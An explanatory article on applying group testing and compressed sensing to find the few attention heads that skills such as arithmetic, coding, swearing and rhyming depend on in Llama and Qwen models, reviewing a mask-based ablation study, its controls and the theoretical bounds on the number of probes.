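# How many probes it takes to locate the few active parts of a large model

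## What is being located, and what counts as a probe

A large language model is a neural network with many internal parts, and sometimes one skill, such as arithmetic, depends heavily on only a handful of them. Researchers can look for that handful by disabling the parts one at a time and seeing what breaks, but the number of tests then grows in proportion to the number of parts. Sparse recovery, a body of mathematics that statisticians and engineers developed for other purposes, can reduce the number of tests. Researchers disable many parts at once, in different combinations, and work out from the results which parts matter. The theorems of sparse recovery give a number of tests that is sufficient if the important parts are few and some further conditions hold.

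### Heads, ablation and the support

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. The model is a stack of layers, each of which adds to these lists, partly through its attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as a device for moving information from one token to another. For each token, the head computes weights over the tokens of the text, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, multiplies that sum by its own matrix, and adds the product to the token's residual stream. For example, a head might carry a name from the start of a sentence to the place where the model has to predict the next word. The heads in a layer work in parallel, without using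 each other's output.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads behind skills such as arithmetic and writing code. The models they studied included Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 1,920. A search could also take single neurons or whole layers as its candidates. N stands for the number of candidates, whatever their type.

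Ablating a part means switching it off. Bair and colleagues ablate a head by setting its output to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream while the rest of the model runs as before. If the intact model answers 80% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly, and 50% with a given head off, removing that head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points.

A skill depends on few parts when removing them greatly lowers accuracy on the skill but barely lowers it on unrelated tasks. The comparison with unrelated tasks matters because a model that produces gibberish after an ablation will also fail at arithmetic. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had found for a task and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Those heads are necessary for the skill but far from sufficient, so a successful search finds only some of the parts the skill needs.

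The active parts are the ones that matter for the skill. Their number is k, and the set of them is called the support. In a real model many parts probably have some small effect, so the searcher must either set a minimum effect size or fix k in advance and take the k parts with the largest effects.

A probe is one test of the model that returns one reading. In a search by ablation, each probe asks the model the whole set of questions with some chosen parts off, and the reading is its accuracy. The mask records which parts are off in that probe. It is a row of N zeros and ones, where 1 means "off", and q is the fraction of ones. The design Φ is a table with M rows and N columns, in which each row is the mask of one probe. A recovery method estimates the support from the M readings.

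One-at-a-time search also fits this description. Its design has N rows with a single 1 in each. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,024 passes through the questions, and if only five heads matter, nearly all of those passes show no effect.

Group testing began when Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed screening American conscripts for syphilis by pooling blood from several men, testing the pool, and retesting the men individually only if the pool was positive. Compressed sensing, the counterpart for numerical readings, dates from 2006. Donoho (2006), in *Compressed Sensing*, and Candès and Tao (2006), in *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that if a long list has few large entries, a small number of measurements, each mixing many entries, is enough to reconstruct it. They also showed that linear programming, a standard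 optimisation technique, can do the reconstruction.

### Two models of a reading

Group testing and compressed sensing differ in what they assume a probe returns. Compressed sensing works with the additive model, in which a reading is the sum of the effects of the parts tested, plus noise. Let xⱼ be the effect of switching off part j, in points of accuracy: negative if accuracy falls, zero if the part is inactive. Let yᵢ be the change in accuracy, relative to the intact model, in probe i. Then

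yᵢ = Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + noise,

or, for all the probes together, y = Φx + noise. Since every Φᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, the sum simply adds up the effects of the parts that are off. The noise has two origins. A test set is finite, and with a hundred questions a single changed answer moves the accuracy by a whole point. Effects also fail to add up exactly, and Bair and colleagues count that discrepancy as noise too.

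Group testing works with the yes/no model:

yᵢ = 1 if the mask of probe i includes at least one active part, and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, write the yes/no model as a logical OR over the active parts and treat it as the Boolean counterpart of the additive equation. A pool with five infected samples gives the same result as a pool with one. Accuracy is a number, so applying the yes/no model to a language model also requires deciding how large a drop counts as a yes.

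An example with eight parts illustrates both models. Suppose that only part 6 is active, that removing it lowers the score by 30 points, and that there is no noise. Each part gets a three-digit binary label, from 000 for part 1 to 111 for part 8. Probe 1 switches off every part whose label has 1 as its first digit, probe 2 does the same for the second digit, and probe 3 for the third.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Part 6 | Part 7 | Part 8 | Additive reading | Yes/no reading |
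|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | | |
| Effect x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Probe 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −30 | yes (1) |
| Probe 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no (0) |
| Probe 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −30 | yes (1) |

From top to bottom, the yes/no readings spell 101, which is the label of part 6. The same three masks find whichever part is active. Testing one part at a time can take seven probes, because the eighth part is known to be active only after the other seven prove harmless. The gap widens quickly with N. Labels for 1,024 parts have ten digits, so ten probes are enough, while testing one part at a time can take 1,023. This is an ideal case, though. In a language model with 1,024 heads, each mask would switch off 512 of them, and the model would presumably get every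 question wrong, whichever head was active.

The labels also work only if exactly one part is active. Part 1, with the label 000, is never off, so three readings of "no" could mean that part 1 is active or that nothing is. *Efficient (nonrandom) construction and decoding for non-adaptive group testing* (2018) describes a repair that doubles the number of probes by adding the opposite of every mask, with zeros and ones exchanged. Every part is then off in exactly three of the six probes. Under the rule that Aldridge and colleagues give for reading the outcome with eight parts, no positive readings mean no active part, three mean one, and more than three mean at least two.

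Now suppose part 3 is also active, and removing it causes a drop of 20 points. Each of the three original masks now includes an active part, so the yes/no readings are 111 and the search wrongly identifies part 8, which is inactive. The additive readings are −30, −20 and −30. A single active part could not produce them, because it would cause the same drop in every probe that switched it off. But two other pairs could. Parts 6 and 8 would give the same readings if removing them caused drops of 10 and 20 points, and so would parts 3 and 8 if removing part 8 caused a drop of 30 and removing part 3 a gain of 10. A fourth probe, with parts 1 to 4 off, identifies the right pair. The true pair gives −20, parts 6 and 8 would give 0, and parts 3 and 8 would give +10. With yes/no readings, all four probes return "yes", which fits nine of the 28 possible pairs. Numerical readings therefore carry more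 information per probe, as long as they are accurate enough to distinguish a drop of 20 points from one of 30.

### Features in a layer's activations

The additive equation also describes a search for the features that are active on one input, without switching anything off. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a city. The researcher has the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its neurons produced when the model processed that input.

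Features may be hard to locate because they can share neurons. Researchers call this sharing superposition and usually attribute it to a shortage of room. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, and activations mix the contributions of several features. Elhage and colleagues noted a related shortage in the residual stream, which must carry the output of every feed-forward layer even though a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

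In the equation y = Φx + noise, y is now the list of activations. The vector x holds the strengths of the features, nearly all of which are zero on any one input. Column j of Φ is the pattern that feature j produces across the neurons.

| | Search by ablation | Search in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (N) | heads or other parts | features |
| Support | parts that a skill depends on | features active on one input |
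| One measurement | a run of the model on the questions | the activation of one neuron |
| Number of measurements (M) | as many runs as the budget allows | as many neurons as the layer has |
| Origin of the design Φ | the researcher's choice of masks | the model's training |

In the search by ablation, each measurement requires another run of the model, and a researcher who is unsure of the result can take more. In the search in activations, one run gives all the measurements at once, but the researcher can't add neurons to get more and may have to estimate Φ before using it. Ablation shows what the skill depends on, whereas a feature can be active on an input without influencing the answer.

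The word "probe" may be confusing here because interpretability researchers often use it for a linear classifier trained to detect some property in activations. These linear probes don't involve masks.

### What the savings rest on

Group tests save work only if k is small compared with N. Dorfman calculated that if 1% of the men are infected, his two-step scheme with pools of 11 needs 20% as many tests as individual testing. At 15% infected, the best pool size needs 72% as many, and at 30% it needs 99%. He also required that observing a group be easier or cheaper than observing its members separately. Ablation meets this requirement, since a run with fifty heads off takes about as long as a run with one head off.

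The additive model also requires that effects roughly add up. Addition is exact inside the residual stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes how every head adds a vector that stays available to all later layers. But accuracy is measured at the end, after those layers have transformed or amplified the vectors. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the basic case of interaction, in which a head takes the output of a head in an earlier layer as its input. If two such heads are useless without each other, switching off both lowers accuracy no more than switching off either, so adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice. Accuracy also has a floor, so a model that starts at 80% cannot lose 50 points for each of two heads. Bair and colleagues therefore claim only that the effects of the few heads that matter for a task are approximately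 additive.

Lastly, the probes must be varied. If two parts are off in exactly the same probes, their columns in Φ are identical, and no recovery method can determine which of the two caused a drop. If the columns are merely similar, a little noise is enough to hide the difference. *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Wakin, 2008), a survey of compressed sensing, requires incoherence of the measurements as well as sparsity of the signal. Random masks are the simplest way to get variety. If a separate coin toss decides whether each part is off in each probe, the chance that two given parts share the same status in all of twenty probes is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With q at one tenth instead of one half, two parts agree in any one probe with probability 0.82, mostly because both are on, and the chance that they agree in all twenty rises to nearly 2%.

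## A published search: task heads in Llama and Qwen models

In work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Bair and colleagues used random masks to search three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion. They looked for the heads responsible for four skills: mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming. In the clearest cases, switching off five heads cut a model's score on one skill by more than half and lowered its score on general benchmarks by about one point.

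### From a hundred questions to five heads

The procedure starts with a set of questions small enough to run through the model hundreds of times. For mathematics, Bair and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. For code, they took 100 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. They wrote their own tests for swearing and rhyming. The swearing test has 12 prompts for lists of swear words, and the score is the number the model produces relative to the intact model. The rhyming test has 113 prompts and is scored with a pronouncing dictionary. The search used about half the prompts in each of these two tests.

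They drew the masks in two ways. For random masks, a separate weighted coin toss decides whether each head is off, so by chance some heads are off far more often than others. With balanced masks, which they call stratified, every head is off in about the same number of probes. The fraction q is small in both designs, usually 1, 2 or 5%. For GSM8K on Llama-3.1-8B, they settled on 100 balanced masks with q at 2%, so each probe switched off about 20 of the 1,024 heads and each head was off in about two probes.

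They ran one probe per mask and fitted the Lasso to the readings. The Lasso chooses the effects xⱼ and a baseline β₀ that minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is the accuracy itself, not the change in accuracy, so the formula needs a baseline. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the readings. The second adds up the sizes of the effects, and λ sets its weight. A hundred readings cannot determine 1,024 effects, because infinitely many lists of effects fit them exactly. The second term favours lists in which most effects are zero. Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and warn that higher values set more of the estimated effects, or all of them, to zero. The five heads with the most negative estimated effects are the estimated support.

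Turning each head off in only two probes can be enough to find an important one. Suppose one head matters a great deal and is off in probes 7 and 52. About nineteen other heads are off in probe 7, and any of them could have caused the drop in accuracy there. But most of those nineteen are also off in some other probe where accuracy was normal. Only the important head was off in both bad probes, and one large coefficient for it explains both drops at a lower penalty than separate coefficients for two other heads would. This reasoning fails with 100 balanced masks and q at 1%, the lowest setting that Bair and colleagues recommend, because each head is off only about once, so the heads that share a mask have identical columns.

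The searcher then switches off the five heads together and asks the model the same questions again. Bair and colleagues did this for several combinations of M and q and kept the combination for which switching off the heads did the most damage. They then tested that choice on the full datasets and on general benchmarks. The full datasets include the questions used in the search. This overlap hardly matters for GSM8K, where the hundred questions are a small share, but six of the twelve swearing prompts had already been used to find the heads.

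### The damage from five heads

The table gives Bair and colleagues' results for balanced masks. Each cell shows the change in score, in points, after switching off the top five heads, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. The intact model's score is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 ± 6.9 (32.9) | −6.9 ± 1.1 (32.2) | −73.0 ± 25.0 (100) | −32.7 ± 7.7 (41.6) |
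| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 ± 6.5 (65.7) | −10.4 ± 5.9 (46.2) | −36.0 ± 16.0 (100) | −20.1 ± 16.3 (67.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 ± 6.8 (78.5) | −11.7 ± 3.8 (58.4) | −80.0 ± 6.0 (100) | −18.3 ± 4.5 (65.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 ± 9.2 (63.5) | −49.0 ± 4.3 (53.6) | −21.8 ± 7.2 (100) | −17.4 ± 1.3 (29.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 ± 4.4 (82.6) | −34.9 ± 4.1 (37.6) | −61.2 ± 29.7 (100) | −27.7 ± 10.3 (38.9) |
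| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 ± 4.7 (45.8) | −36.0 ± 0.0 (36.0) | −32.6 ± 30.2 (100) | −30.1 ± 10.7 (56.6) |

The results are most consistent for mathematics, where every model lost about half or more of its GSM8K score. On code, the Qwen models lost more than 90% of their MBPP score, and the largest lost all of it in every run, whereas the Llama models lost only about a fifth. For swearing, the two larger Qwen models show a spread of about 30 points across runs, presumably because some draws of the masks led to the right heads and others missed them.

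The general score is the average of four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage), BoolQ (yes/no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Removing the GSM8K heads lowered it by 1.0 point on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and by no more than 1.3 points on any model. Removing the heads for any one skill lowered it by at most 3.7 points. Scores on a single benchmark sometimes fell further. Removing the code heads of Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its HellaSwag score from 80.4 to 71.3, and removing its rhyming heads instead lowered it to 70.5.

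Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise skills more strongly, because removing five heads lowers their scores by more points. The evidence for this is weak. Llama-3.2-1B started with only 32.9 points on GSM8K and lost 69% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 52% of its points. Qwen-2.5-14B lost far fewer points than Qwen-2.5-7B in both mathematics and swearing.

In all four general benchmarks the model chooses between given answers, whereas GSM8K and MBPP require it to write one, so a head that the model needs for any long written answer could be mistaken for a mathematics head. A second mathematics benchmark, Arithmetic, helps to tell the two apart because it consists of bare calculations for which the model only has to choose an answer. Switching off the GSM8K heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its Arithmetic score by 60.2 points (spread 4.3), even more than its GSM8K score. Switching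 off the heads that the search found with Arithmetic lowered its GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly, with its Arithmetic score falling from 68.3 to 14.7. In these two models, the heads do seem to be used for calculation.

In Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, removing the GSM8K heads lowers the GSM8K score by two thirds but the Arithmetic score by only 2.0 points, less than the spread of 3.4. The model therefore doesn't need those heads to calculate. Code shows a similar pattern. Removing the MBPP heads lowers the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by about 16 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 4.0 and 2.0 points in the two smaller Llama models.

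Earlier work on how models do arithmetic adds support for the search's results in Llama-3.1-8B. The search returned heads L15H13 and L16H21 (head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16) with both GSM8K and Arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already studied these two heads in Llama-3-8B. When that model is about to answer a calculation, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the operator. The mask search did not place L2H2 among its top five heads.

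### Damage per evaluation

Bair and colleagues compared the masks with two slower methods on Llama-3.1-8B. One-pass search switches off each head once and picks the five whose loss does the most damage. Greedy search permanently switches off the head whose loss does the most damage, retests the others, and repeats until it has five. An evaluation is the same as a probe.

| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
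|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −55.4 (5,120 evaluations) | −20.0 (5,120) | −87.5 (5,120) | −59.3 (5,120) |
| One pass | −47.9 (1,024) | −17.0 (1,024) | −59.9 (1,024) | −43.4 (1,024) |
| Random masks | −39.5 (200) | −9.4 (200) | −85.4 (400) | −28.3 (100) |
| Balanced masks | −48.4 (100) | −16.0 (200) | −85.4 (200) | −34.5 (100) |

On GSM8K, balanced masks did as much damage as a full pass with a tenth of the evaluations, and nearly as much as greedy search with a fiftieth. They also matched or beat random masks on every skill without using more evaluations.

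However, these figures overstate how well the balanced masks work. They have no reported spreads and apparently come from single runs, and all four are better than the three-seed averages for the same model and skill. The average is 40.6 points for GSM8K, compared with 48.4 here, and 18.3 for rhyming, compared with 34.5. With the averages instead, the full pass does better on mathematics, code and rhyming, and the masks do better only on swearing. The full-pass results may also come from lucky or unlucky runs. Overall, 100 or 200 balanced masks produce most of the damage that a full pass does for mathematics and code, but less than half of it for rhyming.

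In one experiment, the drop on GSM8K grew with the number of masks, averaging 40.6, 44.1 and 52.4 points with 100, 200 and 300 masks, with spreads of 6.8, 10.3 and 3.9. The general score also fell slightly further, by 1.6 points with 300 masks. But in a separate comparison with ProxySPEX, a method that also models interactions between heads, 300 masks gave a drop of only 41.1 points, which makes the benefit of the extra masks less certain.

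Damage doesn't show whether the search found the right heads. Bair and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the one-pass ranking's top heads that the mask search returned.

| Masks | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The averages cover three seeds, so a recall of 0.50 for the top two means three hits out of six, and 0.67 means four. Guessing would almost never produce a hit among 1,024 heads, but even 300 masks missed about half of the top five. Bair and colleagues attribute the low recall to how few heads matter: removing just L15H13 and L16H21 lowers the score by about 35 points, and the order of the remaining heads is mostly noise. Low recall can also be harmless. In the one balanced search on GSM8K for which they list the heads, L16H21 ranks fourth, so it would count as a miss among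 the top two even though it was one of the five heads they switched off.

The published lists of heads support this explanation. For each skill, all four methods find the same one or two heads: L15H13 and L16H21 for GSM8K, L24H31 for MBPP, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming. The lists otherwise have little in common. For swearing, no other head appears on more than one list, and L11H2 alone accounts for 82 of the 85 points lost. The search seems able to find one or two dominant heads with few probes, and the other places among the five mostly serve as a margin for error. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports an independent check with a similar result, in which random masks recovered some dominant heads but not every set of five.

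### The price of tuning

The 100 or 200 evaluations in the comparison don't include those needed to choose M and q. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks and with q at 1, 2 and 5%, which makes nine combinations. Running each combination separately takes 3 × (100 + 200 + 300) = 1,800 evaluations, plus nine to test the resulting sets of heads. The searcher can cut the 1,800 to 900 by drawing 300 masks for each value of q and fitting the Lasso to the first 100, the first 200 and all 300.

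A full pass over Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 probes and has no such settings to choose. Tuning from scratch saves at most 12% of those probes, and without reuse it takes three quarters more probes than the full pass. On the four models with fewer than 800 heads, the full pass needs fewer probes than the grid, with or without reuse. On Qwen-2.5-14B, which has 1,920 heads, the grid saves about half the probes with reuse and 6% without.

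Bair and colleagues never chose more than 200 masks for any of the 24 combinations of model and skill, and their most common value of q was 2%. A searcher who skips the grid and uses 200 masks at 2% needs a fifth as many evaluations as a full pass over Llama-3.1-8B, at the risk of a poor setting. The best q varied between skills on most models, but on Qwen-2.5-14B it was 5% for all four, so tuning on one skill would have been enough for the others.

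The grid should also have a greater advantage over a full pass in larger models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B and 16,128 in Llama-3.1-405B. A grid of 900 evaluations would take about a sixth as many evaluations as a full pass on the first and an eighteenth as many on the second. This assumes that the same grid would still work, which results from models of up to 14 billion parameters can't establish. At 2%, each mask would switch off more than 300 heads of the largest model. If that model could tolerate losing only 20 at a time, switching off every head twice would take about 1,600 masks.

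Two members of the group returned to the full pass for their next search. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. They used three models, each with about 3 billion parameters and 576 to 672 heads. After switching off each head individually, they tested every pair and trio among the ten most promising, which added 165 evaluations. The total was 741 to 837 evaluations, fewer than the tuning grid's 900. They also kept the search questions separate from the test questions, and used 2,000 search questions for most tasks instead of 100.

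Every reported combination of model and task had heads whose removal raised the score. Removing up to three heads raised SmolLM3's score on Arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 68.0% to 74.3%. The other gains were between 1.3 and 5.2 points. Some effects in x are therefore positive, and a search that keeps only the most negative coefficients misses them. Positive effects can also mislead a search with masks, because the effects of a harmful head and a useful head partly cancel out when both are off in the same probe.

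Nguyen and colleagues also list 36 layers and 576 heads for Qwen-2.5-3B, while Bair and colleagues list 32 layers and 512 heads. The larger figures must be right, because Bair and colleagues report a head in layer 32 of this model and another in layer 33, counting from zero.

### Random heads and other controls

Bair and colleagues tested whether removing any five heads would hurt Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a spread of 5.8. Removing the selected heads lowered it by 40.6 points, far outside that range. On MBPP, the drop was 11.7 points with the selected heads removed and 1.2 with random heads removed. Removing random heads lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 0 to 3 points, except for a slight gain on Arithmetic.

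The same control gives a rough estimate of the noise that a task head's effect has to stand out from. If effects add up, switching off the twenty heads in a typical mask would lower the GSM8K score by about 24 points, with a spread of about 12 from one mask to the next. Averaging over the two probes in which a given head is off reduces the spread to about 8. The strongest GSM8K head lowers the score by 28 points when switched off alone, so it stands out clearly, but a head with a five-point effect does not, which would explain why the methods agree on so few heads.

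Setting a head's output to zero may also give later layers an input unlike any they have received before, and this could lower accuracy even if the head's work didn't matter. Mean ablation is less disruptive because it replaces the head's output with its average value. Applied to the top five GSM8K heads, it lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on GSM8K and 55.4 on Arithmetic, compared with 40.6 and 60.2 when the outputs were set to zero. Given spreads of 4 to 9 points, the two methods agree. However, this comparison tests only the final ablation, so we don't know whether a search with mean ablation would have picked the same heads.

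The selected heads are not sufficient for a skill, but small sufficient sets may still exist. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam et al. found several such sets for the same task in Llama 3 family models, and also found that a head's role depends on which other heads are present. These findings fit poorly with Bair and colleagues' conclusion that transformers organise their skills modularly.

### Universal heads

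Removing some heads hurts performance on nearly every task. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found twelve across all three Llama models and the two larger Qwen models, all in the first or second layer. The table shows the effect, in points, of removing each of the three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Head | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
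| L0H31 | −9.1 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −12.5 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | −16.7 | +0.8 |

"Universal" is somewhat exaggerated, since the model can still rhyme without any one of the three heads and can still do MMLU without L1H31. But removing these heads causes a different type of failure from removing task heads. Without L1H29, the model often repeats a single sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP it writes a function that tests for prime numbers, whatever the task, and on HumanEval it prints strings of backticks.

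The mask search sometimes returned these heads, and Bair and colleagues removed them before measuring the damage to each skill. They stress that their method doesn't look for heads that affect only one skill, and that the heads it finds turn out to be specific anyway. Part of that specificity, which shows up as small losses on general benchmarks, comes from this filtering. Someone searching for the heads behind a single skill would need the same filter, so they would have to test the candidates on at least one unrelated task. With five candidates, this adds only a handful of evaluations.

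Universal heads also make some probes nearly useless. A mask that turns off L1H29 or L1H31 reduces GSM8K accuracy almost to zero, so the reading gives almost no information about the other heads in the mask. At the settings for Llama-3.1-8B, this would affect about four of the hundred probes. Since each head is off only about twice, a task head that is off in one of those four could lose half its evidence. Once a model's universal heads are known, the simplest remedy is to leave them on in every mask.

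Attention patterns can help identify dispensable heads without ablation. Many heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switched off single heads in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that removing heads of this kind hardly changed accuracy on MMLU. A searcher could drop such heads from the candidates to reduce N, but might miss one that matters. Sok and colleagues saw occasional losses from removing them in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. L0H31 in that model attends overwhelmingly to the start marker, yet the model cannot solve a single HumanEval task without it.

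### Hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also tried the method on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If such knowledge depended on a few heads, a developer might disable it by switching them off. The attempt failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the top five heads lowered the biology score from 72.5 to 72.0, the chemistry score from 53.2 to 50.0 and the cybersecurity score from 45.9 to 43.3. No other search method did much better, so the failure probably wasn't due to using too few masks. More likely, no small set of heads carries this knowledge, in which case the sparsity assumption fails and more probes won't help.

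Unlike the larger Llama model, the two smaller ones each have a head whose removal sharply lowers scores on WMDP and MMLU but barely changes other benchmarks. Removing L0H14 from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its average over WMDP and MMLU from 52.7% to 24.4%, about what guessing between four options would give. Removing L0H22 from Llama-3.2-1B had the same effect. One head is unlikely to hold the model's knowledge of both virology and law, and Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model handle the format of the questions. Without them, the model may still know the answers but be unable to pick the right option. ARC Challenge is also multiple-choice, and removing the heads did not hurt its scores, so the format must be narrower than multiple choice in general.

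## The fewest probes that suffice, in principle and with a practical method

Bair and colleagues settled on 100 or 200 masks by trying several settings and keeping the one that did the most damage. The theory of sparse recovery lets us calculate such numbers in advance from N and k alone. Some are the minimum for any recovery method, however long it computes. Others are enough for a particular method that runs in seconds. All of them assume idealised readings, and most assume masks that switch off far more heads than a language model can lose and still work.

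### Counting the possible supports

With yes/no readings, the limit comes from counting. Each reading has two possible values, so M readings have at most 2ᴹ possible outcomes. To identify the support with certainty, the searcher needs a different outcome for every support that might be the true one. There are C(N, k) of these, the number of ways to choose k parts out of N, so

M ≥ log₂ C(N, k).

Aldridge and colleagues call this the counting bound. It holds for every design and recovery method, even an adaptive search, because M yes/no answers can come out in only 2ᴹ ways.

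Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. That is just under 2¹⁹, so finding two active heads takes at least 19 probes. There are about 9.3 trillion sets of five heads, slightly more than 2⁴³, so finding five takes at least 44. The table gives log₂ C(N, k) for a few other cases.

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1,024 | 19.0 | 43.1 | 78.1 |
| N = 100,000 | 32.2 | 76.1 | 144.3 |

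Testing parts one at a time takes almost a hundred times as many probes for 100,000 parts as for 1,024, but the counting bound less than doubles. Each doubling of the total number of parts, N, adds only about one probe per active part to the bound. The number of active parts, k, matters much more, since doubling it nearly doubles the bound.

Tolerating an occasional failure saves very few probes. According to Aldridge and colleagues, if every support is equally likely, the probability of finding the right one is at most 2ᴹ / C(N, k), so each probe removed halves this limit. For five heads among 1,024, the limit is 95% with 43 probes, 12% with 40 and less than 0.1% with 33.

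To get close to the bound, probes should return "yes" about half the time, because a result that is nearly certain in advance gives almost no information. If there are k active parts and each part is switched off with probability q, a probe returns "no" with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With five active parts, this probability is one half when q is about 13%. Each probe would then switch off about 133 of the 1,024 heads, whereas Bair and colleagues switched off about 20.

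### Random masks and elimination

The counting bound shows that 43 probes are too few, but not that 44 are enough. Scarlett and Cevher (2015), in *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models*, proved that independent random masks do nearly as well as the bound allows. If k grows no faster than N^(1/3), the threshold for noise-free yes/no readings is k log₂(N/k) probes, which is the leading term of log₂ C(N, k). As N grows, the probability of error tends to 0 with any fixed percentage more probes than this, and to 1 with any fixed percentage fewer. Adaptive searches have the same threshold, so in this range drawing all the masks beforehand takes no more probes, to leading order.

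For 1,024 heads, N^(1/3) is about 10. When k grows faster than N^(1/3), independent masks run into a problem that Aldridge and colleagues call masking, in which an active part is off only in probes where another active part is also off. Its own effect then never shows, and a smaller support without it fits the readings equally well. This happens mostly to parts that, by chance, are off in very few probes. Balanced masks prevent these low counts, and they meet the counting bound until k grows faster than about N^0.41, or about 17 for 1,024 heads. Beyond that point, no design fixed in advance can meet the bound.

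These results assume a recovery method that can, if necessary, go through every possible support. Aldridge and colleagues describe one that picks the smallest support consistent with all the readings. In general this is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. Elimination is much faster, and a searcher can do it by hand on a small table. Aldridge and colleagues use an example with seven parts and five probes:

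| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Part 6 | Part 7 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Probe 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Probe 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Probe 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Probe 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Any part that was off in a probe with the reading "no" must be inactive. Probe 1 rules out parts 1, 3 and 6, and probe 3 rules out part 5. Parts 2, 4 and 7 remain. The method COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) stops here and labels all three active. It never misses an active part, but it may also label inactive parts as active.

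The DD method (definite defectives) then looks for a "yes" that only one remaining part can explain. Only part 2 can explain probe 4, and only part 4 can explain probe 5, so both must be active. Part 7 was off only in probe 2, together with parts 2 and 4, so the readings would be the same whether it is active or not. DD classifies it as inactive because active parts are rare. Its answer, parts 2 and 4, is also the smallest support that fits the readings. DD never includes an inactive part but may miss an active one.

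A short calculation gives the number of probes that COMP needs. To clear a given inactive part, a probe must switch it off and leave every active part on, which happens with probability q(1 − q)ᵏ. This is largest when q is about 1/k, and its value is then about 1/(ek), where e is 2.718. After M probes, a given inactive part is still uncleared with probability of about e^(−M/(ek)). Multiplying by N gives the expected number of uncleared parts, which falls below one when

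M > ek ln N.

For N = 1,024 and k = 5, this is 94 probes. DD still works when a few inactive parts are left uncleared, as long as they are much fewer than the active ones, so it needs only ek ln(N/k) probes, or 72. That formula holds for k up to about √N, which is 32 here. For larger k, DD needs ek ln k probes, and no other recovery method can do better with independent masks.

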